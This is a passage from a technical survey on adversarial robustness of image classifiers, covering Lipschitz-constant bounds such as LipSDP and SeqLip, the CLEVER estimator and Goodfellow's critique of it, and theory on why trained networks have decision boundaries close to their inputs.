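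Suppose an image has a margin of 2 and the true cross-Lipschitz constant is 4, which guarantees that there is no adversarial example within a distance of 2/4 = 0.5. Overestimating the constant as 8 lowers this distance to 0.25, which is still safe. Underestimating it as 2 raises the distance to 1, but there may be an adversarial example between 0.5 and 1. Sampled gradients and successful attacks give only lower bounds on the constant, so they can't certify a safe distance.

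### The product of layer norms

The oldest upper bound multiplies one number per layer. In the $\ell_2$ norm, a linear layer with weight matrix $W$ stretches the difference between two inputs by at most its spectral norm $\|W\|_2$, which is the matrix's largest singular value. ReLU and tanh activations never increase a difference. A network with $K$ linear layers therefore satisfies

$$L \leq \prod_{k=1}^{K} \|W_k\|_2$$

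Programs compute each spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $W$ and its transpose until the vector settles on the direction that $W$ stretches most. The full matrix of a convolutional layer is often too large to write out, so *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) extended the method to these layers by computing the multiplications with automatic differentiation. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early gives a product of norms slightly too small to be a strict upper bound.

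Some components add further factors to the bound. Luo and colleagues list a Lipschitz constant of about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, so twelve GELU layers can multiply the bound by about 4.3. A residual block adds its input to the output of a branch of layers, so its constant is at most 1 plus the branch's. Sixteen blocks whose branches each have a constant of 1 therefore have a bound of $2^{16}$, or 65,536.

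A very small network shows why the product is loose. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, use one with two hidden neurons that approximates a cosine curve. It simplifies to

$$f(x) = \tanh(x+1) - \tanh(x-1) - 0.5$$

Both weight matrices of $f$ have spectral norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the product bound is 2. The slope of $f$ is the difference between two tanh slopes, each between 0 and 1, so its absolute value can't exceed 1 and peaks at about 0.93. The bound is loose because the first layer always moves the inputs of both neurons in the same direction, while the second layer responds most when their outputs move in opposite directions.

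The bound's looseness compounds with depth. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with 20 neurons per layer on two-dimensional inputs, for which a grid search over the whole input space approximates the true constant well.

| Layers | Product of spectral norms | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

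The product was about five times the grid-search value with four layers and over 1,100 times with ten. SeqLip, an improved method, accounts for how well consecutive layers line up. It lets each neuron's slope take any value from 0 to 1 and finds the combination that passes on the most stretch from one layer to the next. For the two-neuron tanh network, it gives a bound of 1.

In an idealized case where each layer stretches one random direction much more than all others, SeqLip lowers the bound by a factor of about $\pi$ for every activation layer. A network with five linear layers has four activation layers, so its bound falls by a factor of nearly 100. The improvement is much smaller for trained networks. For a ten-layer MNIST network, it was a factor of 5.4, compared with about 30,000 in the idealized case.

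For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the product was 36.2 million. With that constant, a logit margin of 10 guarantees an $\ell_2$ distance of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, or about one twenty-thousandth of an intensity step in one pixel value. SeqLip lowered the estimate to 5.45 million, but it relied on gradient ascent to choose the slopes and kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. Both shortcuts can make the result too small, so this figure isn't a proved upper bound.

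### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the exact Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of $W_2 D W_1$ over all on-off patterns of the neurons that some input produces. The diagonal matrix $D$ has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. With $n$ neurons, there are up to $2^n$ patterns.

Scaman and Virmaux proved that even deciding whether the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is below a given number is NP-hard. Their proof starts from a known NP-hard problem, maximizing a convex quadratic function over a hypercube. They build a network whose on-off patterns correspond to the corners of the cube, so computing its Lipschitz constant would solve the original problem.

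Luo and colleagues report a 2020 result by Jordan and Dimakis that the Lipschitz constant also cannot be approximated efficiently under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that certain logic problems take exponential time. Jordan and Dimakis's program, LipMIP, uses integer programming to compute exact constants of ReLU networks for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, but no such program can be fast on every network if the hypothesis holds. Grid search is practical only for inputs with about five dimensions or fewer.

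### Semidefinite bounds

A tighter upper bound uses what is known about the activation functions. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, which compares two inputs and tracks how each neuron changes between them. Let $\Delta z_i$ be the change in the input to neuron $i$ and $\Delta\phi_i$ the change in its output. For ReLU and tanh, the output moves in the same direction as the input and by no more, so

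$$\Delta\phi_i\,(\Delta z_i - \Delta\phi_i) \geq 0$$

LipSDP looks for non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ and the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|\Delta f\|_2^2 + 2\sum_i \lambda_i\, \Delta\phi_i\,(\Delta z_i - \Delta\phi_i) \;\leq\; L^2\,\|\Delta x\|_2^2$$

holds for all changes, treating each $\Delta\phi_i$ as a free variable. The sum is never negative, so the inequality implies $\|\Delta f\|_2 \leq L\|\Delta x\|_2$, and $L$ is a valid upper bound. Finding the best weights is a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which a certain matrix must have no eigenvalues of the wrong sign. A solver can find its global minimum.

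In the tanh network, both neurons' inputs change by $\Delta x$, and the output changes by $\Delta\phi_1 - \Delta\phi_2$. With both weights equal to 1, the left-hand side becomes

$$(\Delta\phi_1 - \Delta\phi_2)^2 + 2\Delta\phi_1(\Delta x - \Delta\phi_1) + 2\Delta\phi_2(\Delta x - \Delta\phi_2) = \Delta x^2 - (\Delta x - \Delta\phi_1 - \Delta\phi_2)^2$$

This is never more than $\Delta x^2$, so LipSDP proves a bound of 1, which is half the product bound and close to the true value of 0.93.

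LipSDP's bound can still be loose because it doesn't account for which on-off patterns of the neurons are possible. For example, the function $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two ReLU neurons are never on together, but LipSDP includes the case where both are on and gives a bound of 2, the same as the product of norms.

This example also weakens one piece of evidence for LipSDP's accuracy. Fazlyab and colleagues concluded that their bounds for MNIST networks with five hidden layers nearly equaled the true constants, because the bounds were close to the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they treated as a lower bound. In the example, that norm is also 2, twice the true constant, so it is not a lower bound. It is guaranteed to be one for a ReLU network if some input turns every neuron on, but such an input may not exist. LipSDP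 did give tighter bounds than SeqLip in the experiments.

LipSDP, which computes an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, originally had three versions, one of which was wrong. The fastest version uses one weight per layer, and a slower, more accurate one uses one per neuron. The third added constraints on pairs of neurons and appeared to be the most accurate, but Pauli and colleagues showed that it was invalid, using a tanh network as a counterexample. The pairwise constraint implies that if the inputs to two neurons change by the same amount, their outputs must also change by the same amount, which is false when their biases differ. For the tanh network, the constraint would imply that the output is constant, so any positive number, however small, would pass as an upper bound. The other two versions remain valid.

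Semidefinite programs need a lot of time and memory. For networks with one hidden layer, the version with one weight per neuron took 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 12 minutes with 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues also handled a 500-layer network with 50,000 neurons in about 12 minutes by splitting it into five-layer parts and multiplying their bounds. But multiplying the bounds brings back some of the looseness of the layer-by-layer product.

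*Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) estimates that the largest workable matrix constraint on a computer with 120 GB of memory has a size of about 1,800, and uses 1,400 in practice to leave memory for other computations. The exact limit depends on the solver and the shape of the network. In LipSDP's original form, the matrix has a row for each input value and each neuron, so a CIFAR-10 network needs more than 3,072 rows.

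In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) reduced the computation LipSDP needs without loosening its bound. They replaced its large matrix constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. This is possible because only neighbouring layers interact directly, so most of the matrix's entries are zero. The method helps most with deep networks.

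Another approach avoids the solver by accepting weights that may not be the best. Any weights that satisfy LipSDP's constraint give an upper bound, and Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, show that one such choice gives the product of spectral norms. An earlier method, ECLipsE-Fast, computes a better choice layer by layer. Syed and Hu generalize it by multiplying each layer's weights by a constant between 0 and 2, which ECLipsE-Fast fixes at 1.

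On the tanh network, ECLipsE-Fast gives a bound of 1.41, between the product bound of 2 and the LipSDP bound of 1. Raising the constant to 1.9 lowers the ECLipsE-Fast bound to 1.03. In a deep network, the best constant for each layer depends on all the later layers, so there is no simple rule for choosing the constants. But every choice gives a valid bound, so one can compute several and keep the smallest.

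Training a network to have a small LipSDP bound is also difficult. The constraint is convex in the $\lambda_i$ but not in the network's weights, so standard gradient-based training can't enforce it directly. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) proposes a convex reformulation of the constraint.

All these bounds are for $\ell_2$ perturbations. On an input with $n$ values, an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can have an $\ell_2$ size of up to $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. On CIFAR-10, turning an $\ell_2$ radius into a guaranteed $\ell_\infty$ radius therefore means dividing it by $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55.

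### Local bounds for ReLU networks

A bound that covers only a ball around one image can use the fact that many neurons don't switch on or off within that ball. Luo and colleagues describe Fast-Lip, a 2018 method that starts by computing a range for the input to each neuron over the whole ball. A neuron is always on if its range is entirely positive, always off if its range is entirely negative, and undecided otherwise.

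Fast-Lip then bounds each entry of the gradient. In a network with one hidden layer, an entry is the sum of contributions from the neurons that are on. Suppose four neurons would contribute 2, −3, 1 and −4. If nothing is known about which neurons are on in the ball, the entry could be anywhere from −7 to 3, so its absolute value is at most 7. If the first neuron is always on, the second is always off and the others are undecided, the entry lies between −2 and 3, so its absolute value is at most 3. The dual norm of the vector of these bounds, one for each entry, is an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant.

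A larger ball leaves more neurons undecided, and the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the advantage over a global bound shrinks.

### Attention layers and vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches, represents each patch as a vector called a token, and combines the tokens with attention layers. For a matrix $x$ with one token per row, standard dot-product attention computes

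$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{(xW_Q)(xW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_K}}\right)xW_V$$

where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are weight matrices and $d_K$ is a fixed scaling number. The output for each token is a weighted average of transformed tokens, and the softmax sets the averaging weights from products of pairs of tokens. The input therefore affects both the values and the weights used to average them.

For large inputs, this makes the slope grow without limit. Take two tokens that are single numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and set all the weight matrices and $\sqrt{d_K}$ to 1. The first output is

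$$y_1 = p\,x_1 + (1-p)\,x_2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x_1(x_1 - x_2)}}$$

Dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, as Kim and colleagues proved in 2021. For example, at $x_1 = 0$, the derivative of $y_1$ with respect to $x_1$ is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{x_2^2}{4}$, which is 1.5 when $x_2$ is 2 and about 2,500 when $x_2$ is 100. The derivative grows because a small change in $x_1$ shifts attention weight from one value to the other, and a larger $x_2$ increases both the shift and the distance between the values.

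Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the inputs to a vision transformer are bounded and local bounds are enough. Luo and colleagues compare three of these bounds for a single attention layer. A 2024 bound by Hu and colleagues has a factor of $n(n+1)$ for $n$ tokens, while a bound by Castin and colleagues from the same year grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. With 197 tokens, a common size for a vision transformer, $n(n+1)$ is 39,006 and the corresponding term in the second bound, $\sqrt{4n+1}$, is about 28.

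In 2025, Yudin and colleagues refined the bound by using the softmax weights themselves. With $P$ for the matrix of these weights and $A = W_Q W_K^\top/\sqrt{d_K}$, their bound is

$$\|W_V\|_2\left(\|P\|_2 + 2\|x\|_2^2\,\|A\|_2\,\max_i \|\text{diag}(P_i) - P_i^\top P_i\|_2\right)$$

where $P_i$ is the row of weights for token $i$. The last factor measures how easily the weights can shift. It is zero if a token puts all its weight on one token, $1/n$ if it spreads the weight evenly over all $n$, and 1/2 if it splits the weight evenly between two. The weights depend on the input, so a certified radius requires the largest value of this bound over the whole ball, which takes more work than computing it at the image.

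Bounds for single layers don't yet give a useful bound for a whole network. If each of twelve attention layers had a Lipschitz bound of 50, the residual connections would raise each bound to 51, and the product would be about $3 \times 10^{20}$ before counting any other layers. The bound for each later layer also requires a limit on the size of that layer's inputs, which depends on all the layers before it.

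### CLEVER: estimating the largest gradient from samples

Weng and colleagues avoided these products by estimating the local constant from sampled gradients. Their method, CLEVER, works with any network that supports backpropagation, including large ImageNet classifiers. For an image $x$ with predicted class $c$ and a target class $j$, it takes these steps:

1. Draw 1,024 random points uniformly from a ball of radius $R$ around $x$.
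2. Compute the dual norm of the gradient of the margin function, $\|\nabla g_j\|_q$, at each point and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches to get 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper endpoint $\hat{a}$ as the estimate of the cross-Lipschitz constant.
5. Return the score $\min(g_j(x)/\hat{a},\, R)$.

The untargeted score is the smallest result from repeating the procedure for every competing class. Each target class requires 512,000 gradient computations, far more than the attacks described earlier require.

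The fourth step relies on extreme value theory. If the rescaled maximum of many independent samples settles into a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The reverse Weibull family has a finite upper endpoint, which suits gradient norms because they can't exceed the local Lipschitz constant. The probability that a batch maximum is at most $y$ is

$$G(y) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a - y}{b}\right)^{c}\right\} \quad \text{for } y < a$$

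and 1 for larger $y$, where $a$ is the endpoint, $b$ sets the spread and $c$ the shape. The fit extrapolates beyond the largest sample. If the maxima range from 40 to 48 and the fitted endpoint is 50, a margin of 10 gives a score of 0.2.

Weng and colleagues tested the fit of the reverse Weibull distribution with a standard statistical test, which rejected it for almost none of the images. This supports the fit where there are samples, but the estimated endpoint could still be wrong, because a network could have a small, steep region that no sample hits.

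High dimensions make this more likely. Their experiments used $R = 5$. The chance that a uniformly random point in an $\ell_2$ ball of that radius around a CIFAR-10 image lies within 4.95 of the image is $0.99^{3072}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-14}$. Nearly every sample is therefore about 5 away from the image, but the Carlini–Wagner attack found adversarial examples for one of their CIFAR-10 networks at an average distance of 0.37. The samples therefore give little information about the slopes between the image and those examples.

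### How CLEVER compared with attacks

Weng and colleagues compared the scores with perturbations from Carlini and Wagner's attack and an iterative version of FGSM. The table gives the results for $\ell_2$ perturbations with random target classes on 100 ImageNet images, leaving out any that a network misclassified. The last column gives the share of images where the score was larger than the Carlini–Wagner perturbation.

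| Network | Mean CLEVER score | Mean attack distance | Score above attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.299 | 0.647 | 2% |
| MobileNet | 0.439 | 0.603 | 2% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.466 | 0.595 | 23% |

A score above the attack's distance cannot be a valid lower bound. For Inception-v3, almost a quarter of the images had such scores, though Weng and colleagues point out that the excess was usually small. The true share of invalid scores may be higher, because an attack can overestimate the minimum distance.

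The mean score was also too high on some smaller networks. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, when the target was the most likely wrong class, the mean score was 0.599 and the mean attack distance was 0.262. For an MNIST network with a capped version of ReLU, the mean score exceeded the mean $\ell_2$ attack distance for all three kinds of target.

In $\ell_\infty$, none of the scores for the ImageNet networks exceeded an attack distance, but the gap was large. With random targets on ResNet-50, the mean score was 0.002, while the mean attack distance for iterative FGSM was 0.012. A gap like this could mean that the score is too low or that a better attack exists, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between the two.

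Weng and colleagues also argue that networks with higher scores are the ones that attacks show to be more robust, but the evidence is mixed. For random targets in $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10, defensive distillation raised the mean score from 0.146 to 0.307 and the mean attack distance from 0.372 to 0.624. But in the table above, the two measures rank the three ImageNet networks in opposite orders. The attack distances for those networks are close together, so their ranking by distance is uncertain.

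CLEVER improved on an older sampling method that fits an extreme value distribution to slopes between pairs of points. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the older method estimated a mean distance of 2.5 for random targets, almost seven times the distance the Carlini–Wagner attack needed.

### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that an estimate of a lower bound isn't a lower bound. His counterexample takes a fragile network $g$ and first rounds each input value up to one of $c$ levels per unit:

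$$f(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}$$

With 255 levels, the rounding barely changes the image, so the network is still about as easy to fool. But $h$ is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient is almost certainly zero at every random sample. CLEVER then treats the network as constant and returns the highest possible score, $R$.

The staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's theory doesn't apply to it. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the constant finite. As the ramps get narrower, the chance of sampling one falls towards zero.

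For an image, the ramps have to be extremely narrow for sampling to miss them, because a single pixel value on a ramp can produce a nonzero gradient. CLEVER's 512,000 samples around a CIFAR-10 image contain about 1.6 billion pixel values. If ramps take up a fifth of each step, as in Goodfellow's illustration, practically every sample will hit some. If they take up one part in $10^{11}$, the chance that any sample hits one is below 2%. The estimate is then very likely zero, even though the slope of $10^{11}$ on the ramps makes the true local constant enormous.

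Goodfellow also pointed out that computers round numbers, so a function that is Lipschitz in theory changes in small jumps in practice, and a saturated neuron's gradient can round to exactly zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user can't tell from a high score whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

### The reply and what it settles

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a white-box tool for network designers, who know about any rounding step and can use BPDA to skip it when computing gradients. CLEVER also uses logits, which avoids a saturated softmax, and samples many points, which may help it escape a small region with misleading gradients.

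They tested this on DenseNet-121, a 121-layer ImageNet classifier, with two steps that block gradients. One reduced each colour value from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. The table shows mean $\ell_2$ scores for 100 images, excluding misclassified ones.

| | Most likely wrong class | Random class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, no added step | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
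| CLEVER with BPDA, 3-bit colour | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| CLEVER with BPDA, JPEG | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack distance | 0.206 | 0.528 | 0.661 |

With BPDA, the added steps lowered the scores by 19% to 28% instead of inflating them. BPDA therefore solves the problem in the staircase example if the evaluator knows which step blocks the gradients and has a good substitute for it. However, the test had only one set of attack distances, not a separate set for each added step, so it doesn't show whether the scores were below the distances needed to fool the altered networks.

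Goodfellow's main objection still holds. BPDA doesn't reveal masking that users haven't noticed, such as numerical saturation inside the network. It also gives weaker protection with CLEVER than in an attack, where one can check any success on the real network. CLEVER has no such check, so a poor differentiable substitute can inflate the score unnoticed.

With BPDA, the sampled gradients are also those of the network without rounding. Rounding can turn a tiny change in a pixel value into a full step, so even the exact Lipschitz constant of the unrounded network wouldn't certify a radius for the rounded one. The scores for Inception-v3, an ordinary network with no added masking, were too high, and BPDA doesn't correct that.

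### A second-order version

The same paper extends CLEVER to networks with smooth activations by using the gradient at the image and a limit on how fast it can change. Let $\gamma$ be the margin $g_j(x)$, $b$ the dual norm of its gradient at the image, and $a$ the largest norm of its matrix of second derivatives within the ball. For any perturbation in the ball,

$$g_j(x+\delta) \geq \gamma - b\|\delta\|_p - \frac{a}{2}\|\delta\|_p^2$$

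Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for the size of the perturbation gives the guaranteed distance

$$\min\left\{\frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 2a\gamma}}{a},\; R\right\}$$

With $\gamma = 2$, $b = 1$ and $a = 3$, this is about 0.87. As $a$ approaches zero, the first term approaches the first-order estimate $\gamma/b$, so the formula is that estimate corrected for curvature. It doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because their gradients jump at the kinks.

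Weng and colleagues can compute $b$ exactly, but they estimate $a$ from samples with the same extreme value method, so this score isn't a proved lower bound either. They compared the two scores on a seven-layer tanh network for CIFAR-10. With random target classes, the original score averaged 0.049 and the second-order score 0.036, while the Carlini–Wagner attack needed 0.264. The second-order score was higher than the original for 24% of images with random targets, 46% with the least likely class as the target and 82% with the most likely wrong class.

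If both scores were proven lower bounds, one could use the higher one for each image. With sampled estimates, picking the higher score also makes the result more likely to be too high.

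## Why trained networks have decision boundaries close to their inputs

A network's score usually depends a little on each of thousands of pixel values, and an attacker can change all of them at once, so the decision boundary can be very close to an image. Theorists have proved that this happens in networks with random weights. They have also proved that gradient-based training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one would fit the same data. It is less clear how much of the fragility of real image classifiers comes from the networks and how much from the images.

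### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations were based on the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Engineers choose ReLUs and similar activations because nearly linear networks are easier to train, but a small input change in the right direction can greatly change a linear score.

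An image with 8 bits per value can't record differences smaller than 1/255, so changes of about that size shouldn't affect a classifier's output. But by the dual-norm formula, changing every input by $\epsilon$ can change a linear score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, which is $\epsilon m n$ for $n$ weights of average size $m$. This effect grows with $n$, even though the $\ell_\infty$ size of the input change is still $\epsilon$.

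*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) corrected one part of this argument. Neurons with more inputs typically have smaller weights, because initial weights are set to keep signals from growing or fading from layer to layer. With $n$ inputs, a typical weight is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the score moves by about $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. The table shows how far a change of one intensity step per value can move a linear score.

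| Image | Values | All weights of size 0.01 | All weights of size $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 5.9 | 1.5 |

If the weights in the last column have random signs, the score is typically no larger than 1, so changing each value in the ImageNet picture by one step is usually enough to reverse the score's sign.

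Shallow classifiers are fragile in this way too. When Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to change MNIST pixels by up to 0.25, a classifier with no hidden layers got 99.9% of the digits wrong, compared with 89.4% for a deeper network. But they pointed out that deep networks, unlike linear models, can represent functions that stay flat around each training image and still separate the classes. The linear argument explains how small changes cause errors in a network that is nearly linear around its inputs, but not why training produces such a network.

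### How gradients grow with image size

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended the $\sqrt{n}$ result from one neuron to deep ReLU networks at the start of training. They assumed independent weights with the usual initial scale, and that each ReLU layer switches off half its neurons regardless of the weights. To compare norms fairly, they let the allowed perturbation grow with the number of input values $d$ as $\epsilon_p = \epsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$, which keeps the typical change per pixel constant. The largest first-order change in the loss $J$ is then

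$$\epsilon_p\,\|\nabla_x J\|_q \;\propto\; d^{1/p} \cdot d^{1/q - 1/2} = \sqrt{d}$$

for every $p \geq 1$, because $1/p + 1/q = 1$. In $\ell_2$, the gradient norm doesn't depend on image size, and the effect grows only because the allowed perturbation does. In $\ell_\infty$, the allowed perturbation stays fixed and the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm grows.

The architecture has little effect on the size of the derivatives of the output with respect to the input pixels. Each derivative is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the output. Wider layers create more paths but have smaller initial weights, and the two effects cancel. The theorem covers fully connected and convolutional networks but not residual ones, and average pooling makes the derivatives smaller. Starting with smaller weights wouldn't help, since the signal in a deep network would fade before it reached the output.

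To test whether the pattern holds after training, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. For each size, they trained convolutional networks with similar structures and the same number of parameters. Accuracy didn't depend on image size, but the average $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and PGD attacks succeeded more often on larger images. Strong adversarial training removed this dependence on image size.

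Gradients were also much larger on test images than on training images. The researchers suggest that away from the training data, networks may revert to the gradient properties they had at initialization.

### Networks with random weights

For random networks, theorists have proved how close the boundary is. These results concern two-class networks in which the sign of a single output $f(x)$ decides the class. A ReLU network without biases satisfies $f(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x$. If its gradient points in a random direction, it is almost perpendicular to the input, and the product is typically only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of what it would be if the two were parallel. The first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary is therefore

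$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2} \approx \frac{\|x\|_2}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This is 1.8% of the input's length for 3,072 values and 0.26% for 150,528. The estimate is reliable only if the gradient changes little over that distance. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove this for the network

$$f(x) = \frac{a_1\,\psi(w_1 \cdot x) + \dots + a_k\,\psi(w_k \cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}}$$

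where $\psi$ is the activation function, each $a_i$ is randomly 1 or −1, each $w_i$ is a random vector of length about 1, and $x$ has length $\sqrt{d}$. For a smooth activation, the proof has three steps:

1. The output is small. Each term in the sum has a size of about 1 and a random sign, so the sum is about $\sqrt{k}$, and dividing by $\sqrt{k}$ leaves about 1.
2. The gradient is not small. It is a sum of $k$ random vectors divided by $\sqrt{k}$, so its length is also about 1.
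3. The gradient changes slowly. The matrix of second derivatives has a norm of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors, so moving a distance $r$ changes the gradient by about $r/\sqrt{d}$. This is negligible until $r$ approaches $\sqrt{d}$, the length of the input itself.

The output therefore falls almost linearly and reaches zero after a distance of about 1, so one gradient step of roughly that length changes the class. A ReLU network has no second derivatives at its kinks, so the researchers bound the change in its gradient directly.

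*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) had earlier proved a similar result for deeper networks whose layers shrink quickly in width. The proof shows that the gradient stays large throughout a small ball around the input because enough neurons remain active in every layer. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) removed the requirement that layers shrink. Each theorem in the table holds with high probability over the random weights for any fixed nonzero input or, in the two-layer case, any fixed input of length $\sqrt{d}$.

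| Result | ReLU networks covered | Attack | Perturbation relative to $\|x\|_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fixed depth, each layer much narrower than the one before | many tiny gradient steps | $1/\sqrt{d}$, up to logarithmic factors |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers, more neurons than inputs but not exponentially many | one gradient step | about $1/\sqrt{d}$ |
| Bartlett and colleagues | fixed depth, no layer extremely narrow compared with the widest | one gradient step | $1/\sqrt{d}$ times a constant that grows exponentially with depth |

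Depth has to be limited because, as Bartlett and colleagues also prove, a random network can compute an almost constant function if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of $d$, and there is then no decision boundary near the input.

Trained networks aren't random, so these theorems don't apply to them directly. In a small test, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to separate even from odd MNIST digits. They scaled every image to length 28, which makes the predicted distance to an adversarial example about 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found one within a few units. This roughly fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the trained networks were fragile for the same reason as random ones.

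### Why training can miss a robust network

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, analyse trained networks with two layers. Their starting point is a theorem that Lyu and Li proved in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) and that other researchers later strengthened. It applies to gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and to the logistic or exponential loss. Once a ReLU network $N_\theta$ of a suitable form classifies all its training examples correctly, further training turns its weights $\theta$ towards a solution of the first-order optimality conditions for

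$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\,N_\theta(x_i) \geq 1 \text{ for every example } i$$

where the label $y_i$ is 1 or −1. Solving this problem gives the largest score margin for weights of a given total size. For a linear classifier without a bias, it also puts the boundary as far as possible from the closest training examples, because the norm of the weights is the slope of the score. In a two-layer network, the size of the weights and the slope of the score can come apart.

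Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with $d$ training examples that are all perpendicular to each other. Take $d = 400$. Example $i$ has the value 20 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and half the examples belong to each class. Two networks with one hidden neuron per example both output exactly 1 or −1, as required, on every example:

$$N(x) = \sum_j y_j \max\!\left(0,\, \frac{x_j}{10} - 1\right) \qquad\qquad N'(x) = \sum_j y_j \max\!\left(0,\, \frac{x_j}{20}\right)$$

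In $N$, the bias of −1 keeps each neuron off until its own input value exceeds 10, so no perturbation shorter than 10 can change the sign of the output on a training example. In $N'$, every neuron is at the point of switching on. Raising each of the other class's 200 input values by 0.2 adds 0.01 to the output of its neuron. Together, these 200 neurons contribute −2 to the network's output, which changes it from 1 to −1. This perturbation has length 2.83, and one about half as long reaches the boundary.

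The sum of squared weights and biases is 804 for $N$ and 401 for $N'$. If both networks were scaled to the same sum, $N'$ would have about twice the score margin of $N$, although its boundary is about seven times closer to the inputs. The biases that make $N$ robust increase its sum without raising its output on any training example.

The theorem covers the networks that gradient flow approaches. It assumes that the $m$ training inputs have length $\sqrt{d}$, that they are sufficiently close to perpendicular to each other and not too numerous, and that each class makes up a fair share of them. Under these conditions, every such network has adversarial perturbations of size proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$. When $m$ is proportional to $d$, this size is constant, while a network with one neuron per example can resist perturbations of size proportional to $\sqrt{d}$.

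The same vector, $\sum_i y_i x_i$ suitably scaled, changes the network's classification of every training example when subtracted from positive examples and added to negative ones. It depends only on the data, so it is also adversarial for every other two-layer network that gradient flow reaches on that data. This matches the finding that the same perturbation is often adversarial for different real networks.

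In experiments with networks trained on random points with random labels, the same direction remained effective with up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, far more than the theorem allows. One small perturbation flipped the classification of every example whose score was within 10% of the smallest margin, and these made up at least 92% of the examples. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

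These results concern training examples and two-layer networks, and maximizing the margin doesn't always make a network fragile. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) describes a counterexample from Min and Vidal's *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024). On clustered data, gradient flow finds certifiably robust shallow networks if the activation is a polynomial ReLU, which raises positive inputs to a power. The network $N'$ shows why this could help. If its neurons' outputs were squared, the perturbation that added 0.01 to each of 200 neurons would add only 0.0001 to each, or 0.02 in total. The nearest boundary would move from about 1.4 away to 14.1 away, which is half the distance between two training examples and the most any classifier could guarantee for both.

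### The universal law of robustness

A network may also be too small to fit its data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting noisy data smoothly takes about $d$ times as many parameters as merely fitting it. For $n$ examples with $d$ input values each, and a model $f$ with $p$ parameters, the law says that with high probability

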